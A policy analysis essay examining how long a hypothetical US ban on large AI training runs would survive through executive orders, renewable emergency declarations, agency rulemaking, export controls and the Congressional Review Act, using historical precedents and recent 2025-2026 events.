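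The order directed officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The text expressly says that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the use of AI to find software flaws and the distribution of fixes. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, gives July 2 as the deadline for the clearinghouse.

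On Thrower's criteria, the order does not look especially durable. Trump issued it when his party held both chambers of Congress, and its opening line cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States," with no particular statute (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). But those criteria are shaky, and the next president's views matter more. A Democrat who took office in 2029 would probably find the order too weak and might replace it with something tougher. A Republican would have less reason to revoke or change it, unless companies came to see the review as a burden. Hayes and colleagues already warn businesses that it could delay their access to new models.

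Revoking the order might also change less than expected. Because the framework is voluntary, companies could keep giving the government early access without it. The clearinghouse and the classified tests would be in much the same position as the AI Safety Institute in 2025. They could easily outlast the order if agencies have the legal power to run them anyway and companies find them useful.

### An order banning large training runs

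Suppose a new president signs an order on Inauguration Day in January 2029 that forbids anyone in the United States to train an AI system using more than 10^26 operations. Suppose too that a statute gives the president this power and that companies obey. The order then stays in force for the whole term unless the president revokes it.

If a candidate from the other party promised in the summer of 2032 to revoke an executive order banning advanced AI, companies could start preparing before the election. The 2024 Republican platform gave them six months' notice that Biden's AI order might be revoked. If the candidate won, aides could have the revocation ready for signature on January 20, 2033, and a company with its chips in place could start a previously forbidden training run that evening.

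The ban would outlast the order if the Commerce Department had already turned it into a final rule. Biden's reporting duty never became a final rule because his order came with less than 15 months of his term left, and the department spent more than ten of them getting to a proposal. A president who acted on the first day of a term would have nearly four years. But the department could easily waste that time if the order set no deadline or only told it to "consider" a rule.

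The ban might also create its own supporters. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a formal model of presidential policymaking, identifies conditions in which a president's action can last because it strengthens a weak group and reduces opposition to that group's goals. A ban on larger training runs could do this by protecting the companies with the best existing models from being overtaken by bigger models, and some of those companies might come to support it. But a company that feared its rivals, at home or in China, would train something better in secret would have a strong reason to lobby for revocation, however profitable the ban had been.

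If the new president revoked the ban, a later one could reinstate it just as quickly, as presidents have done with the Mexico City policy. But companies would still have the models they had trained while it was lifted.

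## Emergency declarations that must be renewed every year

A ban on advanced AI that relied on a national emergency would be an executive order, so a later president could revoke it. It would also lose its legal basis if the emergency declaration lapsed, which happens after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have kept most emergencies going for years or decades, including those declared by a president of the other party, so an emergency ban may be less fragile than the yearly deadline suggests. Most of the recent exceptions were emergencies that the parties disagreed about.

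### How an emergency begins and ends

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop old emergencies from continuing unnoticed. *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (Goitein, 2024) traces the law to a Senate committee that found four outdated emergencies still in effect. President Truman had declared one of them in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and the government was still using it to fight in Vietnam.

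Under the Act, a president first declares an emergency, sends the declaration to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register. The Act does not define an emergency. Before any emergency power is used, the president must name the statutes that he or other officials will use, either in the declaration or in a later order. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 available provisions, on subjects from agriculture to the control of communications. Presidents have used IEEPA far more than any other. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. It also covers only dealings with a foreign connection, so a ban on training by American companies might need a different provision.

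An emergency ends on the anniversary of its declaration unless the president publishes a notice renewing it and sends the notice to Congress in the 90 days before that date. The president or Congress can also end it sooner.

The notice only has to state that the emergency will continue, and presidents can renew several emergencies in one notice. In the Federal Register's *Notice of January 12, 2026* (2026), Trump renewed the emergencies over the southern border and drug cartels. According to *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026), from the immigration lawyers' association AILA, the same notice renewed three more, which he had used to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China.

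When a president or Congress ends an emergency, officials lose its powers, but the National Emergencies Act preserves penalties incurred before it ended. A company that broke an AI ban in the ban's last year could still be punished afterwards if the new administration wanted to prosecute.

### Why Congress can rarely end one

The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot override executive decisions in this way. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which goes to the president for signature like a bill. A president who wants to keep an emergency can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. The president can therefore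 keep the emergency going with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) counts 16 resolutions to end an emergency since 1976, only one of which became law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, and President Biden, who signed it, had already promised to end the emergency in May. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto.

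The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on each emergency. By 2024 Congress should have done this more than 90 times, according to Goitein. The Congressional Research Service found that a Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency in two consecutive six-month periods around 1980, but it found no public record of another such meeting for about 25 years after that.

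The House majority can even prevent a vote. A committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution ending an emergency, and the full chamber should vote within three days after that. In March 2025 House Republicans passed a rule that the days that followed would not count as calendar days toward this deadline. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) explains that the deadline then never arrives, so a resolution can remain in committee without a vote. The House did this again that April and September, according to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026).

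In February 2026 three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat another extension. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* called the victory symbolic because Trump was certain to veto the resolution. The Republican-controlled Senate had also voted against his tariffs on Canada and Brazil and his global tariffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Rebuked Over Canada Tariffs as Midterm Anxieties Grow*, but none of these votes ended an emergency.

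An emergency AI ban would therefore be fairly safe from Congress for as long as the president supported it, unless Congress reformed the Act. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes bills under which an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it, and would then need another vote every year. Opponents in either chamber could then end a ban by blocking the vote to extend it. Trump would almost certainly veto such a reform, according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026), but a president who took office in 2029 might not.

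### The record since 1979

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations between November 1979 and June 24, 2026. Of these, 38 have ended. Presidents ended 32 of them, Congress ended one, and five lapsed when no renewal notice appeared. The other 53 appear to be in force, though two have no renewal notice of their own, probably because they built on earlier emergencies.

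The 38 emergencies that ended lasted a median of about three years. This figure understates how long emergencies last because it leaves out the 53 still in force, which had a median age of about seven and a half years in June 2026. The oldest, which President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 during the hostage crisis, was then 46 years old.

Survival analysis, the method Thrower used to study executive orders, can include both ended and ongoing emergencies by treating each ongoing one as having lasted at least until now. It gives a median duration of about 19 years when applied to the dates in the Brennan Center's list.

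The yearly deadline has rarely ended an emergency. The emergencies on the list have reached roughly 800 anniversaries in total, and an emergency lapsed at only five of them. If an AI ban faced the same risk under a president who supported it, the deadline would add about a 2% chance of losing the ban over a four-year term.

Changes of party in the White House have also ended few emergencies. The table below counts each emergency once, at the first inauguration of a president from the other party.

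| Year of inauguration | Emergencies facing their first change of party | Still in force a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 2 | 1 |
| 1993 | 6 | 5 |
| 2001 | 14 | 13 |
| 2009 | 13 | 13 |
| 2017 | 10 | 10 |
| 2021 | 13 | 9 |
| 2025 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 69 | 61 |

Overall, 88% of emergencies lasted at least a year under a president of the other party. If an AI ban lasted at the same rate, it would have about a 93% chance of surviving one election. This is higher than 88% because the White House has changed parties at only 58% of elections since 1952. The estimate for a contested executive order was 54%.

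But the rate has fallen, from 42 of 45 before 2021 to 19 of 24 since. The three earlier losses also changed fairly little. Presidents ended two emergencies over export controls after Congress revived the law behind those controls. The third loss was a second Iran emergency, from 1980, whose sanctions Carter had already lifted. Some of the five recent losses were real reversals of policy.

### Emergencies that the parties fought over

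Trump declared the border wall emergency in February 2019. He renewed it on January 15, 2021, five days before leaving office, and Biden ended it on his first day as president. Trump declared a new border emergency on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and renewed it a year later.

The emergency over the International Criminal Court has a similar history. Trump declared it in June 2020 to impose sanctions on people connected with the court, which was investigating American personnel over alleged war crimes in Afghanistan. Biden ended it by executive order in April 2021. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025 (White House), and declared a new emergency on February 6.

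Biden declared an emergency over the West Bank in February 2024 and used it to impose sanctions on Israeli settlers who attacked Palestinians. He renewed it on January 14, 2025, and Trump ended it six days later.

These are only three cases, and they stand out because presidents reversed them. Still, they suggest that when a new president dislikes an emergency, its survival rate is close to zero, far below 88%. Both emergencies that Trump restored had been gone for about four years. A similar gap in an AI ban would give companies ample time to develop the systems the ban was meant to prevent.

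The border and West Bank renewals also show how little an outgoing president can do to protect an emergency. Depending on the date of the declaration, the 90-day window may let a president renew an emergency just before leaving office. Suppose a president declares an AI emergency on April 1, 2029, and loses the 2032 election. The next renewal window opens on January 1, 2033, so the president can renew before leaving on January 20. The successor then doesn't need to act to keep the ban in place until April 2034. If the original declaration came in June, the successor would have to renew it within five months of taking office. A well-chosen date could therefore preserve a ban under a successor who was indifferent or too busy to renew it, but a successor who wanted to end the ban still could.

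Barack Obama used the window for a separate Iran emergency, which dates from March 15, 1995. He renewed it on January 13, 2017, a week before leaving office, and Trump published the next notice on March 12, 2018. The Act's wording suggests that Trump's notice was in time, because an emergency ends only on the anniversary of its declaration, which was still three days away. The Brennan Center instead treats this as a technical lapse of two months, apparently on the view that Obama's notice ran for a year from its own date. The sanctions continued throughout, but an AI company with billions of dollars at stake would have good reason to take a question like this to court.

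### Seventeen years of export controls

Presidents have used emergency powers to keep export controls, a large system of restrictions on American companies, in force for many years. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government require licenses to export "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The act had an end date, and Congress repeatedly failed to renew it in time. When it lapsed in 1983, Ronald Reagan declared an emergency and kept the controls in force under IEEPA. According to Goitein, the Congress that passed IEEPA expected presidents to use it to fill such gaps.

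The Brennan Center's list includes six of these export-control emergencies. Several were short because Congress soon revived the law, but one lasted from August 1994 to April 2001. George W. Bush declared the sixth in August 2001, three days before the law lapsed for the last time, and he, Obama and Trump renewed it every August. The controls stayed in force on emergency powers alone for 17 years, through two changes of party in the White House, until Congress gave them a permanent basis in statute by passing the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018. The emergency is still in effect because a few remaining parts of the old law depend on it.

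This is the best evidence that an emergency can sustain a costly restriction on American business. However, the emergency filled a gap in a policy that Congress had already approved by statute and both parties supported. Exporters had long been used to the licensing system, and any president who let the emergency lapse would have freed companies to sell sensitive technology to hostile countries the next day.

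If Congress passed an AI ban as a temporary law and then failed to renew it on time, a president who supported the ban could try to keep it going with an emergency declaration, as Bush did with export controls in 2001. A ban that Congress had never approved would have much less support.

### Declarations that outlast their measures

The Brennan Center's figures measure how long declarations last, which can be much longer than the restrictions they support. In April 2025 Trump declared an emergency over the trade deficit and used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, and on February 20 Trump signed an order ending the tariffs he had imposed under it. On March 24 he renewed the emergency for another year. Renewal took almost no effort, and it kept IEEPA's other powers available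 for use against trading partners.

Other presidents have done much the same. Obama ended the main provisions of a 2003 emergency order on Iraq in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. In these cases, the length of an emergency is a very poor guide to how long its main provisions stay in effect.

The cyber emergency shows how this could happen to a restriction on AI. Obama declared it in April 2015 to sanction foreign hackers, and both Trump and Biden renewed it. Biden also amended it in his AI order, Executive Order 14110. The emergency stayed in force when Trump revoked that order, and he renewed it again in March 2026.

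A future president could attach an AI ban to this emergency, or to another long-standing one, instead of declaring a new emergency. The declaration would very likely last, because later presidents would still want it for sanctions. But they could revoke the ban and keep the emergency, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's AI order.

### Would a ban on American companies last as long?

Most declared emergencies have little in common with an AI ban. By Goitein's count, 72 of the 79 declarations made by May 2024 were solely or mainly for economic sanctions on foreigners. Those foreigners cannot vote in American elections, and few American companies lose much money from any one set of sanctions. Lifting sanctions can also look like a reward for a hostile government.

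Presidents often do not regard these situations as emergencies. In 2015, Obama angered Venezuela's president by declaring the country an "unusual and extraordinary threat." Ben Rhodes, Obama's deputy national security adviser, explained that the United States did not believe Venezuela threatened its security and that the government simply worded such orders that way. Renewing a sanctions emergency is easy partly because hardly anyone in Washington objects.

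Many people would object to renewing an AI ban. Companies that had lost billions of dollars would lobby against each renewal notice, and they could organize around the anniversary because its date is fixed. The president would have to defend the ban every year.

Emergencies over events at home have usually been shorter. George W. Bush ended his Hurricane Katrina emergency after eight weeks. Obama let the swine flu emergency lapse after a year, and the COVID-19 emergency lasted about three. The emergency declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is an exception, but presidents have used it mainly to manage the armed forces.

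Emergencies that restrict what American companies can buy or invest in are a more useful comparison. In May 2020 Trump issued an order that declared an emergency over the power grid and let the Energy Department stop power companies from installing foreign equipment it considered a security risk. Biden suspended the order for 90 days on his first day in office. The emergency lapsed in May 2021, a year after Trump declared it, because Biden didn't publish a notice renewing it.

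But a similar emergency has lasted since 2019, when Trump declared it to let the Commerce Department block dealings in communications technology from hostile countries. Biden kept it throughout his term, and Trump renewed it again in May 2026. Biden's 2023 emergency over American investment in Chinese technology has also survived its first change of party. Both emergencies are aimed mainly at China, which Democrats and Republicans see as a threat.

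How long an AI emergency lasted would therefore depend a good deal on its purpose. One that stopped American companies from supplying advanced chips or models to China could last for decades, as the export controls have. One that stopped them from training models at home would probably be closer to the border emergency, especially if voters came to see it as one party's policy. Nothing in the record justifies lowering the guess that a hostile president would have an 80% chance of ending that kind of ban.

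The annual deadline also lets a president end a ban quietly. A new president who dislikes a ban that most voters support can let the emergency lapse on its anniversary, as Biden did with the power grid emergency, rather than sign a revocation and take the blame for it, as ending an ordinary executive order would require. Supporters of the ban would notice, but they would have no signing to protest against. An emergency ban is therefore slightly weaker than an ordinary order when the president is unenthusiastic but not openly hostile.

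Trump's second-term emergencies should provide better evidence in 2029. He declared nine in the first eight months of the term, a record, and Goitein argues that he used almost all of them to get around Congress on matters such as energy, tariffs and immigration. Diamond found that in a single year Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside IEEPA as any other president this century had issued in a whole presidency. Federal agencies have used the energy emergency, which Trump renewed in January 2026, to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews. If a Democrat takes office in January 2029, it will be an early test of whether a contested domestic emergency can survive a change of party when a large industry wants to keep it. An AI ban would face the same test, but a large industry would want it to end.

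## Agency rules, rescission and the Congressional Review Act

Undoing an agency rule through a new rulemaking can take years, especially if opponents sue. But the Commerce Department can change an export-control rule almost immediately, and a new Congress can quickly cancel a rule that an agency finished late in the previous president's term.

### How a new administration undoes a rule

A new president's options on Inauguration Day depend on how far a rule has progressed. Presidents who take over from the other party routinely start by freezing new regulations. Under a freeze, agencies stop issuing rules and withdraw any not yet published in the Federal Register. The president usually also asks agencies to consider a delay, often of 60 days, for published rules that have not taken effect. A freeze does not affect rules already in effect.

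Suspending a rule already in effect is legally risky. In June 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended parts of an Obama-era rule on methane leaks for 90 days. A federal appeals court struck down the suspension within a month, reasoning that such a delay amounts to amending the rule.

To rescind a rule permanently, an agency must repeat the rulemaking procedure, usually taking comments for a month or two and responding to the significant ones. The White House regulatory office reviews important rules before they are proposed and again before they are made final. Opponents can then sue, and a court that finds the rescission unlawful can restore the old rule.

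### The reasons an agency has to give

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious." The Supreme Court applied this standard to rescission in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Jimmy Carter's Transportation Department had required carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts. Ronald Reagan's department rescinded the requirement in 1981, arguing that carmakers would mostly choose belts that drivers could easily detach. The Court held that an agency needs a reasoned explanation to rescind a rule, just as it does to issue one. The department had not given an adequate explanation because it never considered requiring airbags alone. The department issued a new requirement in 1984.

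An agency that wanted to drop an AI ban would therefore have to consider the obvious alternatives. If it thought a limit of 10^26 operations was out of date, for example, it would have to explain why it did not just raise the limit.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) made it somewhat easier for agencies to change policy. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had started treating a single swear word on television as a violation, after years of letting isolated ones pass. The Court held that an agency must acknowledge the change, stay within its statute and give good reasons, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people rely on the old policy.

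That reliance was central to *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In September 2017, Donald Trump's administration announced the end of DACA, a program that protects from deportation people who came to the country illegally as children. Almost three years later, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the department had ignored how far participants had built their lives around the program and had failed to consider ending its benefits while keeping the protection from deportation. DACA outlasted Trump's first term, even though Barack Obama's administration had created it by memo rather than formal rule.

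These cases would slow an administration that wanted to repeal the ban, but they probably wouldn't stop one that took the time to justify the repeal. Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly, so if a 2027 rule rested on a finding that models above some size could escape human control, officials in 2029 could point to two years of newer models and safety research. Few people could claim to have relied on the ban as DACA's participants relied on that program. The agency that writes the ban can best protect it by collecting thorough evidence, which later officials would have to address.

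### How long rescission takes

Rescission usually takes one to three years, plus any time in court. Trump ordered a review of the Clean Power Plan, Obama's limits on carbon emissions from power plants, in March 2017. The EPA completed the repeal in June 2019, but an appeals court struck it down on January 19, 2021, Trump's last full day in office. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2022. The delay did little harm to power companies because the Supreme Court had put the plan on hold in 2016, but an AI ban already in effect would have continued to bind companies while the agency worked to rescind it.

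Trump's second administration has moved faster. The EPA repealed Joe Biden's greenhouse gas limits for vehicles in February 2026, just under 13 months after the inauguration, and opponents sued. An agency that skips steps to move faster is more likely to lose in court. New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity found that Trump's first administration lost more than three quarters of the lawsuits over its regulatory changes.

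A new administration could end the ban faster if AI companies had already won a case against it in a lower court. It could drop the appeal and let the ruling take effect. Biden's administration did this in March 2021, within seven weeks of the inauguration, to end Trump's "public charge" rule, which made it harder for immigrants likely to need public benefits to get green cards. An agency can also skip public comment if it has "good cause." In April 2025 Trump told agencies to use this exception to repeal rules they considered plainly unlawful, although courts have traditionally read the exception narrowly.

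The procedure might raise the ban's chance of lasting through the next presidential term to about 68%, compared with 54% for an executive order. This is a rough estimate based on how often the White House changes parties. It also assumes that a new president from the other party would try to end the ban 80% of the time, as with an executive order, and that 70% of those attempts would succeed within one term. The 70% is a guess. Even a successful rescission would typically leave the ban in place for a year or more after the inauguration.

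### Why export controls are easier to change

The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual rulemaking procedure and from most court review. Congress wanted the Commerce Department to react quickly to foreign threats. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it generally can't win by showing that officials gave poor reasons for a change. The department can therefore drop an export control as quickly as it adopted it.

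Biden's administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before he left office. It extended licensing for advanced AI chips to most of the world, capped sales to most countries and exempted 18 close allies. For the first time, it also controlled the weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) of the most powerful closed models. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

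According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department announced on May 13 that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation." Officials stopped enforcing it at once. Accounts differ on whether the department ever formally completed the rescission. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a rescission in May 2025, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a "non-enforcement policy." The difference did not matter to exporters, because most of the rule never bound anyone.

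An administration can reverse its own controls just as easily. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July the government agreed to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, and a month later the department began judging license applications for it case by case instead of presumptively refusing them.

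The department had blocked the H20 with an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a license for something it could previously export without one. According to Just Security, the department has used these private letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before imposing broader public limits.

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Someone had reportedly found a way around their safeguards that would let users exploit the models' hacking abilities. The letter required a license before any foreign person could use either model anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not shut out only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

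On June 26 a second letter let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The department removed the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The episode lasted 18 days. The legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model, and Mayer Brown notes that the department had long held that remote access to software was not an export. But the department lifted the restrictions only a week after a customer sued on June 23.

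The brief order may have had a longer effect on how companies behave. The Center for American Progress argues that it turned the voluntary framework in Trump's June executive order into a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, because companies have seen what the government can do to those that don't cooperate. This claim is hard to check, partly because the administration had still not published the framework in October, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*. The order limited who could use two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one.

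### How Congress cancels a rule

The Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent rule without the 60 Senate votes that most legislation needs. The process has five steps.

1. The agency submits the rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The rule cannot take effect before then. A "major" rule, such as one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, generally has to wait at least 60 days.
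2. A member of Congress introduces a resolution of disapproval, normally within 60 legislative days. The wording is fixed, so Congress can cancel the rule but can't amend it.
3. The Senate can pass the resolution by a simple majority if it acts within a similar period. Thirty senators can force it out of committee, and debate can last at most ten hours. The House needs a simple majority too.
4. The president signs or vetoes the resolution.
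5. If the resolution becomes law, the rule loses its force and the law treats it as though it had never taken effect. The agency cannot issue another rule in "substantially the same form" unless Congress specifically authorizes one in a later law.

Legislative days are days on which Congress is in session, so 60 of them usually take several months. If an agency submits a rule with fewer than 60 left in a session, the count starts again on the 15th legislative day of the next session. This lookback gives a new Congress and president time to cancel the last rules of the old administration. At the end of Biden's term, it covered rules submitted on or after August 16, 2024.

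Before 2017, Congress had used the CRA to overturn only one rule, a Clinton-era rule on workplace injuries. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) reports that Congress then used it 16 times in 2017, three times in 2021 and 22 times in 2025. One of the 16 resolutions counted for 2017 became law in May 2018. CRA resolutions make up nearly 20% of the laws passed by the current Congress, according to *Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026).

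Almost all the successful resolutions canceled rules from an earlier administration of the other party, because a president rarely has a reason to cancel his own officials' work. One apparent exception, a 2017 rule that helped consumers sue banks, came from an agency that Obama's appointee was still running. When Congress has tried to cancel a sitting president's rules, presidents have nearly always saved them with a veto. Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) reports that Obama vetoed five resolutions, Trump one and Biden eleven. Congress did not override any of these vetoes.

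Congress can use the CRA to cancel a rule quickly. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bringing Out the Worst in Congress*, which calls for the CRA's repeal, examined 16 of the resolutions that became law in 2025. They took an average of 82 days from introduction to signature, and the fastest took 39. The rules they canceled had taken almost four years to make.

Most late rules survive because Congress has limited time and many of them attract little attention. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* finds that Congress canceled only two of more than 100 major rules that Biden's agencies had issued during the lookback period without a court-approved deadline. An AI ban would face a higher risk than that record suggests. The White House regulatory office had assessed which rules Congress was likely to cancel before approving them, and agencies had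 finished their most important rules early in 2024. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the article, ran that office and may be inclined to credit its planning. An expensive ban on a powerful industry would also be among the first rules any hostile Congress tried to cancel.

People who want an AI ban could also make matters worse by going to court. Five of the 13 rules that Congress canceled by the normal route in 2025 came out late in Biden's term because advocates had sued to force agencies to finish them. Canceling them made similar rules harder to issue. Congress could do the same to an AI ban if a lawsuit forced the Commerce Department to complete it in the autumn of 2028.

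The CRA can also bring a ban back, because a rescission is a rule. In 2020 Trump's EPA rescinded some limits on methane from oil and gas production. Democrats canceled that rescission in June 2021, which put the old limits back in force. If a hostile administration rescinded an AI ban in the last months of its term, a friendlier president and simple majorities in both chambers of Congress could restore it.

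### Older documents and decisions that were not rules

In 2025 Congress extended the CRA to agency decisions that officials had never thought of as rules. Six were plans for managing federal land, the oldest from 2022. The agency had not submitted them to Congress, so the 60-day period had never started. Republicans asked the GAO whether the plans counted as rules. The GAO said they did, and its opinions started the 60-day period. Congress then canceled all six plans.

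In April 2026 both chambers voted to cancel a Minnesota mining moratorium that was more than three years old, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) describes. The center advises agencies to send Congress even guidance documents and similar decisions, so that the time limit for canceling them starts running and eventually expires. An agency enforcing an AI ban would need to do this for every memo explaining how it counts computing operations or what qualifies as a single training run. Otherwise a Congress elected years later could cancel the memo, which might remove much of the ban's practical effect even though the main rule remained in force.

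The other extension, to California's vehicle emission waivers, was more aggressive. Federal law lets California set its own emission standards for vehicles if the EPA grants it a waiver, and Biden's EPA had granted three. Both the GAO and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, concluded that the waivers were not rules under the CRA. The Senate voted to overturn them anyway in May 2025, and Trump signed the three resolutions on June 12. California sued, but the CRA bars courts from reviewing most actions under it, which leaves mainly constitutional arguments. Two appeals courts had already rejected constitutional challenges to the act.

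Republicans have kept using this approach. On December 2, 2026, the Senate's schedule included another resolution against an EPA decision on California's standards for ships in port, according to Newsroom America. If a simple majority of senators can decide what counts as a rule, an agency can't be sure that any of its decisions are exempt from the Congressional Review Act.

### When is a new rule "substantially the same"?

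The damage from a disapproval depends on what the agency can issue afterward. Congress never defined "substantially the same," and for years no court did either. In 2017 Congress canceled a Labor Department rule on drug tests for people claiming unemployment benefits. The department issued a new version in 2019 that gave states more freedom, and Congress let it stand.

The first court ruling came in August 2025, in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*. The FCC had adopted a broad set of privacy rules for internet and phone companies in 2016, including a duty to tell customers about data breaches. Congress canceled the whole set in 2017. In 2023 the FCC adopted a rule about data breaches alone, and industry groups sued.

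A panel of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the FCC by two votes to one. The majority compared the two rules as wholes and found that they were not substantially the same, because one covered privacy in general and the other only data breaches. It added that the data breach provisions also differed in details, such as how companies had to notify customers.

The dissenting judge compared the new rule with only the matching part of the old one and found the changes trivial. The CRA borrows a definition under which a rule can be "the whole or a part of an agency statement." The judge therefore reasoned that canceling the 2016 rules canceled each of their parts, and that the FCC could not bring any of them back.

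On July 31, 2026, the Sixth Circuit vacated the panel's decision and granted a rehearing before the full court (*Ohio Telecom Ass’n et al. v. FCC et al*, 2026). The industry's lawyer argued that the panel's approach would let an agency split a canceled rule in two and reissue both halves (Neenan, *Telecom Industry Groups to Sixth Circuit*, 2026). The government replied that Congress could cancel the new rules too. At the October hearing, judges asked both sides tough questions (Neenan, *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act*, 2026).

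The government's reply is weaker than it sounds, because Congress would need the signature of a president whose own agency had just issued the rules. But the industry's position would have drastic effects on large rules. Suppose the Commerce Department issued a rule that banned training runs above 10^26 operations, required companies to report smaller ones and set security standards for model weights. If Congress canceled it, the panel's approach would probably let a later administration reissue the reporting requirement alone, while the dissent's approach would bar it from reissuing any of the three parts. To avoid this, the department could issue the ban as a separate rule, so that Congress could cancel it without canceling the less controversial parts.

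Neither approach would do much to preserve the ban itself. A new rule with the same ban and a limit of 2 × 10^26 would look like an attempt to get around Congress, and AI companies would sue immediately. A ban based on dangerous capabilities instead of computing power would have a better chance of surviving, but no one could be confident that it would.

The department would be in a somewhat stronger position if a statute required it to regulate. Congress had ordered agencies to write six of the 16 canceled rules that the Center for Progressive Reform examined. An agency still has to write a rule after Congress disapproves its first one, so a later administration could use that duty to justify a different version.

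### The same ban in March 2027 and October 2028

Suppose an AI disaster changes Trump's mind, and the Commerce Department bans large training runs under a statute that clearly allows it. The ban is an ordinary rule, not an export control. In January 2029 a president who opposes the ban takes office, and majorities in both chambers of Congress also oppose it. The table compares what happens if the department issues the ban in March 2027 and if it issues the same ban in October 2028.

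| | Issued in March 2027 | Issued in October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's first chance to cancel it | Ends later in 2027, subject to Trump's veto | Cut short when Congress adjourns |
| Second chance under the lookback | None | Opens around early February 2029 |
| How the new president ends it | A new rulemaking, then probably lawsuits | A signature on a resolution of disapproval |
| Likely end | 2030 or 2031 | March or April 2029 |
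| How a later president can restore it | Another rulemaking | Only with a new law from Congress |

March 2027 is unrealistically soon, since no agency has proposed such a rule, but any date before the summer of 2028 should give the same result. Exactly when the lookback starts depends on how many days Congress meets in 2028, so a careful agency would finish the rule by that spring.

The veto protects the ban in 2027 and 2028 even though Democrats will control Congress. They will not have a veto-proof majority in either chamber, as Dorf (2026) points out in *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?*. Once the time for a resolution runs out, opponents can no longer use the CRA against the March 2027 version, provided the department submitted it properly. To rescind the ban in 2029, the new president would have to start a rulemaking, and companies would have to obey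 the ban until the rulemaking was finished, unless the administration refused to enforce the ban.

The October 2028 version would take effect in December, after the 60-day wait for major rules. (A version issued after about November 21 would not be in effect by Inauguration Day, so the new president could postpone it.) If a member of Congress introduced a resolution on February 1, 2029, the president would sign it on April 24 if it moved at the average speed of 2025, or on March 12 at the fastest speed of that year. The law would then treat the ban as though it had never taken effect, so a company that had broken it over the winter would probably escape punishment.

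The permanent effect of a disapproval would come later, if voters elected a president in 2032 who wanted the ban back. If the 2027 rule had been rescinded in 2030, the new administration could propose it again in 2033 and finish within a few years. If Congress had disapproved the rule, the administration would first need a law authorizing the ban, which would take 60 votes in the Senate. The date of the original rule could therefore determine whether the executive branch can restore the ban alone or needs an act of Congress.

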